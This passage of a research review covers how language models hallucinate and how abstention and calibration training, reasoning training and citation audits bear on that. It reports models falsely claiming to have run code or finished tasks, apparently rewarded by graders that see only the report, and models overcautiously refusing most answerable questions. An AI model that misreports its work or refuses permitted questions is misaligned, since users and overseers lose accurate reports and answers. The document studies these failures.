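Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, in tests where Llama had documents to consult. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced right answers by about one per hundred questions and wrong answers by seven or eight. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced right answers by six and wrong answers by fewer than four, so most of the answers the model gave up at this step were right.

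### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can instead reward a model for stating accurately how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model does best by stating *q* = *p*, which earns *p*² on average. It therefore gains nothing by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, a trick that can succeed when the reward covers only calibration.

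Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with paragraphs, some of which lacked the facts needed to answer. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness. A lower calibration error is better.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained task, ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Trained task, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
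| Six other tests, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR clearly made the model's stated confidence more accurate, and it lowered accuracy on the trained task by less than one point. It is less clear that it improved the underlying judgement. On the trained task, the probabilities that the ordinary model assigned to the words of its answers had a discrimination of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, so the ordinary model already had this information but its stated confidence didn't reflect it. On the six other tests, the discrimination of those probabilities was only 0.60, so RLCR may have improved judgement in a way that carries over to new subjects.

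A variant that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics had a larger drawback. A short warm-up on written examples of uncertainty analysis raised discrimination on other subjects from 0.60 to 0.66 but cut accuracy on them from 51% to 44%.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar reward to train a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics alone. They then tested it on SimpleQA beside much larger models:

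| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.556 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.664 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.838 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 30.8% | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 6.2% | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 5.8% | 0.704 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro knew the most, but its stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying its errors. The small Qwen model's stated confidence became considerably better at this after training, even though the model learned no new facts and was tested on a subject it hadn't trained on. This is good evidence that training can improve a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, at least in the confidence it states. Qwen's stated confidence was still far too high, although its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46.

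GPT-5 had the best discrimination in this comparison. Yet when Jackson and colleagues told models to answer only if confident, GPT-5's conditional hallucination rate was 81%. The tests differ, but the results suggest that GPT-5's problem was mainly a low threshold for answering. It could often tell its good answers from its bad ones, but it still gave the bad ones instead of abstaining.

### Following a requested threshold

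TruthRL gives each model one built-in level of caution. Kalai and colleagues wanted a single model to follow any confidence target given in the prompt, and Wu and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying the target and the penalty together. Their model did not adjust to the target and refused too often even when the target was zero.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) explained why changing the penalty for wrong answers can have no effect under GRPO. GRPO normally divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome. To fix this, He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the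 rewards at high confidence targets, where the penalties would otherwise dominate training.

With the resulting method, RLEC, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained more often as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, going from about 19% of questions to 49% across eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion parameters showed no such loss.

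RLEC did much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the larger model's accuracy on answered questions fell short of the target by 37 percentage points on average. Both models scored below zero on this benchmark and on AA-Omniscience, so they would have done better by never answering. When He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR at equal answer rates, the two methods had similar error rates. RLEC therefore gives users better control of the threshold for answering, but there is little sign that it better separates right answers from wrong ones.

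Moon had less success with fine-tuning. After training on targets of 0.5 and 0.9, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at a target of 0.5, but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3 and 1% at 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%.

Moon also trained a copy of OLMo using labels based on which questions a different model could answer. This copy chose which questions to answer about as well as the one trained on labels based on OLMo's own ability. OLMo had apparently learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones it could answer itself. In a smaller run with Qwen2.5-7B, labels based on the model's own ability did help, so the result may not hold for every model.

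Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to refuse almost everything. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically. A model that starts out losing more points than it earns can improve its average score just by abstaining. Once every sampled reply to a question is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward, so comparing them does nothing to move the model back towards answering.

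### Where the improvement comes from

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this section's question most directly in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They point out that when two methods answer the same share of questions, one can make fewer errors only by giving better answers or by declining more of the questions it would have missed.

Researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with TruthRL on three sets of factual questions. For comparison, a separate program withheld each original model's least confident answers until the model answered as often as its TruthRL version.

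| Who decides when to abstain | Abstentions on questions the original model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Model trained with TruthRL | 84.3% |
| Program using the probability of the answer's words | 59.5% |
| Program using semantic entropy | 84.6% |

Judged this way, TruthRL was no better at choosing when to abstain than a good outside program. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, with a net gain of about five right answers per hundred questions answered. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only for accuracy and let an outside program decide when to abstain, based on the model's internal activity. At the same answer rates, this method's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, averaged over three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards. R-Tuning did worse than even the untrained models with an outside program attached, with an average error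 rate of 29% against their 24%.

Abstention training is still useful. The program using semantic entropy needs ten extra answers to each question, whereas TruthRL's models answer or abstain in a single reply. Training apparently teaches a model to use information it already had. Users get better decisions about when to answer, although the model may have no better information about its own errors.

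The outside program has the advantage of an adjustable threshold. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstention, and in eight of nine cases the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. In a separate series of runs, increasing the reward from −1 to −0.9 caused a sudden drop in answers, and further increases had little effect. All these experiments used small models and short questions, so the results may not apply to the methods that leading laboratories use.

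### The autumn leaders on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis publishes enough to reconstruct how two of the autumn's leading models reached their scores on version 1.1. If *c* is the share of right answers, *S* the net score and *H* the conditional hallucination rate, all as fractions, then the share of wrong answers is both *c* − *S* and *H*(1 − *c*). Setting these equal gives

*c* = (*S* + *H*)/(1 + *H*)

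Gemini 4 Carbon at its "High" setting has a net score of 54 and a conditional rate of 11%, so its share of correct answers, *c*, is (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59%. For Claude Fable 5.1, subtracting the net score of 46 from the published accuracy of 68% gives a wrong-answer share of 22%.

| | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right, of those right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 93% |
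| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

These figures come from rounded scores, so each could be off by about a point. "Neither" includes partly correct answers as well as abstentions.

Carbon can't have been declining questions at random. If it had, it would have scored about 93% by answering everything, but the best accuracy any model has reached on this test is 68%. Even if Carbon could match that, only about nine of the 36 answers it withheld per hundred questions would have been right. Its low error rate therefore reflects an ability to tell which questions it would probably get wrong, as well as caution.

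It is harder to tell whether Fable 5.1 has worse judgement or just a lower threshold for answering. To match Carbon, it would have to withhold about 17 of its 22 wrong answers and no more than nine of its 68 right ones, and its published scores don't show whether it could.

If a wrong answer does *p* times as much harm as a right answer does good, Carbon scores 59 − 5*p* and Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22*p*. Fable 5.1 is the better choice when *p* is below about 0.5, as it might be for someone collecting leads for a story who will check each one anyway. Carbon suits a pharmacist looking up a dose, or an automated system that acts on answers without review. It also suits a system that searches whenever the model abstains, because a wrong answer would not trigger the search.

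Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest conditional rate on the test, 4%. Its net score is no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, so by the same formula it gets at most about 48% of the questions right and leaves roughly half or more without a full answer. A developer who advertised only the 4% would be hiding from buyers how often the model doesn't fully answer.

### The costs of declining

Over-refusal also occurs with newer methods and without abstention training. The released OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions when Moon gave it the option of replying "I abstain", with a target of 0.5. It would have answered 32% of those correctly. Across Moon's 12 main models, the outside program described earlier answered far more questions at that target and still got 71% of them right. Some GPT-5 and Claude models also refused heavily on Li's knowledge probes, which suggests that commercial models can be overcautious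 too.

Users may prefer a doubtful answer to a refusal, so a developer who trains a model to abstain risks losing customers to a rival whose model guesses. Training a model to state its confidence, as RLCR does, avoids part of this problem because the user still gets an answer and can decide whether to rely on it. This helps only if the stated confidence is accurate and users read it, and on unfamiliar subjects RLCR's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

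Abstention is even harder in long answers. Wu and colleagues note that replacing one claim with "I don't know" can leave the rest of a text incoherent, so they had their model keep every claim and attach a confidence to each, which an interface could use to highlight the doubtful ones. Nobody had labelled the individual claims as right or wrong, so the team had to train the model on whether the final answer was right.

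Multiplying the claims' confidences to get an overall confidence for the answer worked poorly. Ten claims at 80% each give 11% overall, which may suit a wrong answer even though each claim still has fairly high confidence. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to identify the weakest claim. With that method, discrimination between right and wrong claims rose from 0.617 to 0.788, but the share of right claims fell from 56% to 54%. The claims were all steps in mathematical solutions, which depend on one another and lead to an answer that a program can check. A biography has no final answer to train on, so it is unclear how well the method would work for biographies.

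### What would settle it

Evaluators should report discrimination beside every hallucination rate. They could run each model twice on the same questions, once free to abstain and once required to answer, and publish the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions from both runs. That would show how many of the withheld answers were wrong, and how many would have been wrong if the model had abstained at random. They should also publish an AUROC for the model's confidence, which allows comparisons between models that abstain at different rates. Outsiders can do most of this with commercial models. They would have to repeat the runs, because a model's answers can change with the prompt, and Moon found that such changes could alter the conclusion.

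To judge a training method, researchers would also need to compare the same model before and after training, with both versions answering the same share of questions. If the trained model withheld a larger proportion of its own errors than the best outside program could identify in the untrained one, training would have improved judgement. If the proportions were equal, as Zhang and colleagues found for small models, training would only have taught the model to use information it already had. Laboratories could run this comparison on their largest models, testing long answers as well as short questions.

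## Did reasoning training make hallucination worse?

In spring 2025, reinforcement learning seemed to be teaching OpenAI's newest models to guess, although it can also teach a model to abstain. In its April system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3's hallucination rate was twice that of o1, an older reasoning model, on PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people.

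| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less about the world. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall than o1, which led to more correct claims and more incorrect ones. OpenAI added that finding the cause would take more research.

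### More attempts, more errors

If both PersonQA rates are shares of all questions, o1 attempted 63 of every 100 questions and o3 attempted 92. The 29 extra attempts produced 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. On this test, o3 is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the benefit of a right one.

The system card describes PersonQA as a measure of accuracy on attempted questions, but it doesn't state the denominators. The published accuracy can't be a share of attempted questions, because the right and wrong shares would then add up to 100%, and o1's add up to 63%. The hallucination rate could still be a share of attempted questions. In that case, for every 100 questions, o3 attempted 32 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 20 more wrong. With either denominator for the hallucination rate, OpenAI's explanation holds and most of the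 extra answers were wrong.

A lower threshold for answering could explain the whole change from o1 to o3. About 75% of o1's attempts were right, compared with about 41% of the extra attempts o3 made, but any model's success rate falls when it starts answering questions it is less sure of. These figures therefore don't show that o3 had worse judgement than o1. The results for o4-mini look worse, since it attempted 21 more questions than o1 and still got 11 fewer right.

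On SimpleQA, the error rates of o1 and o3 differed by only seven points. That gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because the published error rate for o3 alone fell from 51% in April to 46% in August.

Comparing o3 with o1 also can't show whether reasoning training raises hallucination in general, because both models had that training. On SimpleQA, o1 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers and had a 52% error rate in the August figures. Some change between o1 and o3 made o3 more likely to answer, and OpenAI's account of the number of claims doesn't identify that change.

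### Work that never happened

Some of o3's errors concerned its own actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, found that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have run code it had no way to run. OpenAI later acknowledged that o3 sometimes claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't, or made up past experiences.

OpenAI also tested o3 on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the images removed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time. In two related tests, OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive when its browsing tool was broken, and 47% on certain coding tasks.

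Missing knowledge can't explain these failures, because a model can report that it received no image without knowing anything about the chart. OpenAI suggests that reasoning models may learn to falsely claim success because such claims earn a high reward in training. That is plausible if the grader sees only the model's report.

### Credit for final answers only

The most direct evidence about rewards comes from small models. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but gave a point only for a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of grading for making models guess.

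All four models declined unanswerable questions less often after training. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 30% of word problems with flaws such as missing information before training, and 8% afterwards.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training after replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Each arrow below runs from the model trained without unanswerable problems to the one trained with them.

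| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems | Declined, unanswerable general questions | Right, school mathematics | Right, 2023 competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

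Both versions of each model learned to reason by the same method, and their accuracy on school mathematics stayed fairly close. The difference in refusals must therefore come from the unanswerable problems and the reward for declining to answer them. This mix barely changed the smallest model's refusal rate, but its average rate reached about 90% when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set.

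The change lowered accuracy on the competition problems by 3 to 10 points, though the exact losses are uncertain because that set has only 40 problems. Some of the training labels were also wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, they found that about 13% of its changes had failed. Some of the affected problems may still have been answerable, in which case the reward trained the models to decline questions they could have solved.

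It is less clear that the remedy works for factual questions. The general questions that Shi and colleagues used, such as where all aliens are located, were all unanswerable, so a model that declined everything outside mathematics would have scored 100%. They included no answerable factual questions, which could have shown whether a model was doing this. The TruthRL experiments described earlier are better evidence, because wrong answers rose when abstaining earned no credit and fell sharply when it did.

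### Less abstention on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. It has more than 35,000 of them, drawn from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight, which counts as abstaining in this benchmark.

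AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of the questions they should have declined to answer. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained to reason about. When a question lacked necessary information, the models often invented it and then gave a definite answer.

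However, neither of these models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so its rewards can't have directly caused them to abstain less. Their developers fine-tuned them to imitate the step-by-step work of a stronger reasoning model, and the models may have copied its tendency to always reach an answer.

The effect of reinforcement learning is easier to see in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question over the first two stages, which fine-tuned the model on example answers and then on preferences between answers, but it fell sharply on questions with missing details. Abstention then declined after the last stage, which was reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks with checkable results. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers caused the decline, but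 they didn't test this by varying the reward.

Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), made it more accurate. But it got no better at abstaining on one set of mathematics problems, and got worse on another. This is the best evidence that reasoning itself contributes, because the model's training was the same throughout. Still, a model that has learned always to answer may use the extra time to find a way of answering, so the result doesn't rule out training as the underlying cause. Raising the reasoning effort of o1 gave mixed results.

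The models' written reasoning often expressed doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem can't be solved but fail to decline it. If so, developers may need to focus more on getting models to state their doubts than on improving how well they detect unsolvable problems. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models do so, with little increase in needless abstentions.

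### Flawed steps that build on each other

Long reasoning also gives a model more chances to make a mistake and then rely on it. Shi and colleagues give an example that began as a solvable problem. Someone writes the consecutive whole numbers from 1 up on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. In the unanswerable version, the numbers no longer have to start at 1, so many answers are possible.

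A model trained without credit for abstaining assumed that a math problem involved 18 numbers, although the problem didn't give a total. Its algebra from there was correct, and it answered 37. Checking each later step wouldn't have exposed the error, because those steps follow from the assumption. The version trained with credit for abstaining identified two unknown quantities in the problem and replied "I don't know".

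The example therefore fits the reward-based explanation just as well. The false assumption spread through the working, but the model may have made it only because it needed an answer. Chakrabarti's experiments showed that one false claim can lead to others in long answers. But they were run with reasoning switched off, so they don't show how often this happens in a reasoning model's working.

Several results are evidence against flawed steps being the main cause, since longer reasoning would then usually produce more factual errors. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped models recall many facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly, and on HalluHard a higher reasoning setting reduced GPT-5.2's failures on legal claims. Models can also catch their own mistakes during long reasoning, so its overall effect depends on how often they do.

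### No general increase

OpenAI's tests from August 2025 included both reasoning models (o3 and gpt-5-thinking) and models that answer without long reasoning (GPT-4o and gpt-5-main). Lower scores are better throughout.

| Share that was wrong | GPT-4o | o3 | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, ChatGPT-style prompts, with browsing | 12.9% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Claims, long answers about concepts, no browsing | 0.9% | 5.9% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
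| Claims, long answers about people, places and things, no browsing | 1.1% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Claims, biographies, no browsing | 5.6% | 24.2% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Questions, SimpleQA, no browsing | 52% | 46% | 47% | 40% |

When OpenAI had the models write long answers from memory, o3's error rate was more than four times as high as GPT-4o's in biographies and about seven times as high in the other two sets. This fits the PersonQA results and suggests that o3 has a serious problem with such answers. But o3 matched GPT-4o on ChatGPT-style prompts with browsing and did slightly better on SimpleQA.

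The problem had mostly disappeared by the next generation. gpt-5-thinking did about as well as gpt-5-main on the long answers about concepts and objects, and clearly better on the other three tests. Since gpt-5-thinking also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, that training doesn't have to increase hallucination. But OpenAI ran all these tests and used o3 to grade the long answers, so independent results would be more convincing.

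Search reduced o3's errors, but o3 still had a higher error rate than gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives an error rate of 5.7% for o3's biographies and 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking's.

The results on ChatGPT-style prompts also support OpenAI's point about the number of claims. OpenAI counted an average of 7.7 correct claims per response from o3 and 6.8 from GPT-4o. Given the error rates, this implies roughly 8.8 total claims per response from o3 and 7.8 from GPT-4o. So o3 made about one more claim per response than GPT-4o, and nearly the same share of its claims were wrong.

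### Newer reasoning models

OpenAI changed what it rewarded when it trained gpt-5-thinking. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that wasn't available. In other tasks, OpenAI had disabled a tool or deleted something important from the user's request.

| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
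|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Abstention when called for, AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The large improvements came on tests that closely resembled the new training tasks. gpt-5-thinking still failed to abstain on nearly half of the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, which includes many other kinds. This suggests that the model mostly learned to report particular obstacles and gained less in general caution. OpenAI also estimates that ordinary users encountered less deception, with the rate in a sample of real ChatGPT conversations falling from 4.8% of o3's responses to 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses.

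GPT-5.5 looked like a setback when it launched in April 2026. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reported a conditional hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, although the model had the highest accuracy of any tested. The first row below comes from the accuracy and net score that Jackson and colleagues published for GPT-5.5, and the other rows come from the models' net scores and conditional rates.

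| | Right | Wrong | Neither | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave almost as many correct answers as GPT-5.5 and far fewer wrong ones. Both models reason before they answer, as did the version of Grok 4.20 that had the lowest conditional rate that spring, 17%. Reasoning models evidently differ widely in how readily they guess, so reasoning alone can't explain GPT-5.5's rate.

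GPT-5.5 was also less of a reversal than it seemed. GPT-5 already had a conditional rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience, and gpt-5-thinking's SimpleQA results imply a rate of about 89%. OpenAI had trained the small gpt-5-thinking-mini to abstain far more often, but OpenAI's larger reasoning models continued to guess.

Models' reports of completed work showed a clearer reversal. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents showed a similar pattern. Evidently, teaching one generation of models to admit failure doesn't guarantee that the next will.

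Results for factual questions have since improved. By September, Jackson and colleagues had given GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44. Its accuracy was no higher than about 65%, so it got at most about 21% of the questions wrong, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 on the same version of the test. On the revised version, GPT-6.2 Astra's conditional rate is still 59%, but Artificial Analysis puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, down from 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

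### What would settle it

The evidence suggests that rewards were the main cause. Adding credit for abstaining changed small models' behaviour far more than it changed their ability to reason, and OpenAI's most capable reasoning models no longer have o3's high error rates in long answers. The s1.1 results suggest that reasoning itself may also have a smaller effect. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which change in training made o3 answer so much more often than o1.

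Researchers could separate the two causes by making four copies of one base model and training them on the same questions. Two copies would answer briefly, and two would reason at length before answering. In each pair, one copy would earn credit only for right answers, and the other would also earn some credit for abstaining. The questions should cover facts as well as mathematics, and some should be unanswerable.

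Researchers would then compare the copies on questions about people, a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and long answers. They would count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, then repeat the short questions, telling the copies to answer every one. If long reasoning increased wrong answers only in the pair without credit for abstaining, the reward would be the cause. If it increased them in both pairs, even when the copies answered the same share of questions, the reasoning itself would be adding errors.

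To test whether flawed steps build on each other, researchers could insert a false step into a model's reasoning and record how often the model corrects it before answering. A university could afford the first experiments, since each training run on Shi and colleagues' larger models took about 150 GPU hours. Only the leading laboratories could repeat the experiment on models the size of o3.

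## Invented citations and software packages

Identifying invented citations and software packages takes much less judgement than grading most other hallucinations, because anyone can look up whether a paper or package exists. Researchers have therefore been able to measure how often models invent them and, for citations, how many reach published papers and court filings. The best models now invent far fewer references than ChatGPT did in 2023, but fake references in published papers multiplied until at least early 2026.

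### Invention rates since 2023

Queen and Zou took their citation prompts from Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model wrote 42 short literature reviews on topics typical of first-year university essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. Walters and Wilder counted a cited work as real if its title and authors roughly matched those of an existing work, so a real article cited with the wrong journal name counted as an error rather than a fabrication.

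| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited | 222 | 414 |
| Invented works | 121 (55%) | 74 (18%) |
| Invented works per review | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Real works cited with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |

The share of citations that were invented was two-thirds lower for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works, so the number of invented citations fell by only 39%.

The 2026 models that Queen and Zou tested rarely invented a citation, but the prompts were fairly easy. They covered broad subjects with many well-known sources, and the model could choose which ones to cite. Models can do much worse on specialist subjects. In neurocritical care, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports fabrication rates of 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. In orthopaedics, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that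 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were invented and fewer than half were entirely correct. But in the cardiology test described earlier, where the models had web search, fewer than one reference in 500 was a pure fabrication. The rate depends so much on the subject, the prompt and access to search that no single figure describes how often new models invent citations.

Models also invent citations more often when the cited work is recent. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. The rate was 28% for works dated 2000 and 99% for works dated 2025. This is to be expected, since few documents mention a newly published paper.

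Some of the high rates published this year are for old models. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, invented 28% of its citations and that the small open model Llama 3.1 8B invented 37%. About half of the citations could not be confirmed as real or fake, so the true rates are probably higher.

### Fake references in published papers

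The largest audit of published references, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles.

Invented references are hard to identify because authors made mistakes in references long before ChatGPT, and no database lists every real work. Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to discard entries that weren't academic works, corrected badly extracted titles and searched again. That left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

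The share of references that still had no match had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they took that level as the rate of ordinary errors and attributed only the later excess to language models. If, to use made-up numbers, 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would estimate that models had invented 0.4% of the 2025 references, without identifying which ones.

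| Archive | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for all of 2025. Their data end in August, so the estimate assumes that the trend continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a random tenth of the papers and evidently scaled up the result. The annual figure is therefore much less precise than it looks.

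Papers with more linguistic signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the view that language models are the main cause of the excess. It could also have other causes, such as growth in paper mills, which sell fraudulent research papers, or less complete database coverage of the newest works.

The method also misses some fakes. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and these now include works that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues accepted a work as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it. An invented reference could therefore pass the check if enough authors copied it from one another.

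Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find its title in any of four databases, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Among 97.1 million references, they found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 biomedical papers. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose more than twelvefold, from about four throughout 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 to one in 277, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

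Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice the number that Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of papers. The main reason for the gap is probably that Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed gives each article it lists. An invented article has no such identifier, so this rule would exclude many fakes. Practical Neurology notes this exclusion and also that the audit didn't measure how many fabricated references it missed. The total of 4,046 is therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem. The trend is more informative because the rule was the same throughout, and in both audits the steep rise starts in mid-2024.

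Most affected papers contain only a few fake references among many real ones, which makes the fakes harder to spot. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85% of the fakes were still there. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

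### Fake cases in court

The best-documented individual cases of invented citations come from courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six judicial decisions that didn't exist. When their opponents objected, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected such cases since April 2025 in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out any fake that the court didn't notice. Most entries involve fake citations, but some involve false quotations or real decisions that a party misrepresented.

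Charlotin's database contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Because a running total can only rise, the quarterly figures show the trend better. They have fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. In February, before this decline, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

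That may be right, but the recent figures are probably incomplete. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, November's data imply that courts had decided about 1,630 of these cases by 17 May. The database listed only 1,455 on that date, so Charlotin must have added more than a tenth of them later. Late additions on that scale could erase much of the fall between the first and third quarters, and the fourth-quarter figure is too incomplete to interpret. Judges also rule some time after a party files a document, so the figures lag behind any change in the models.

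### How harm can rise while models improve

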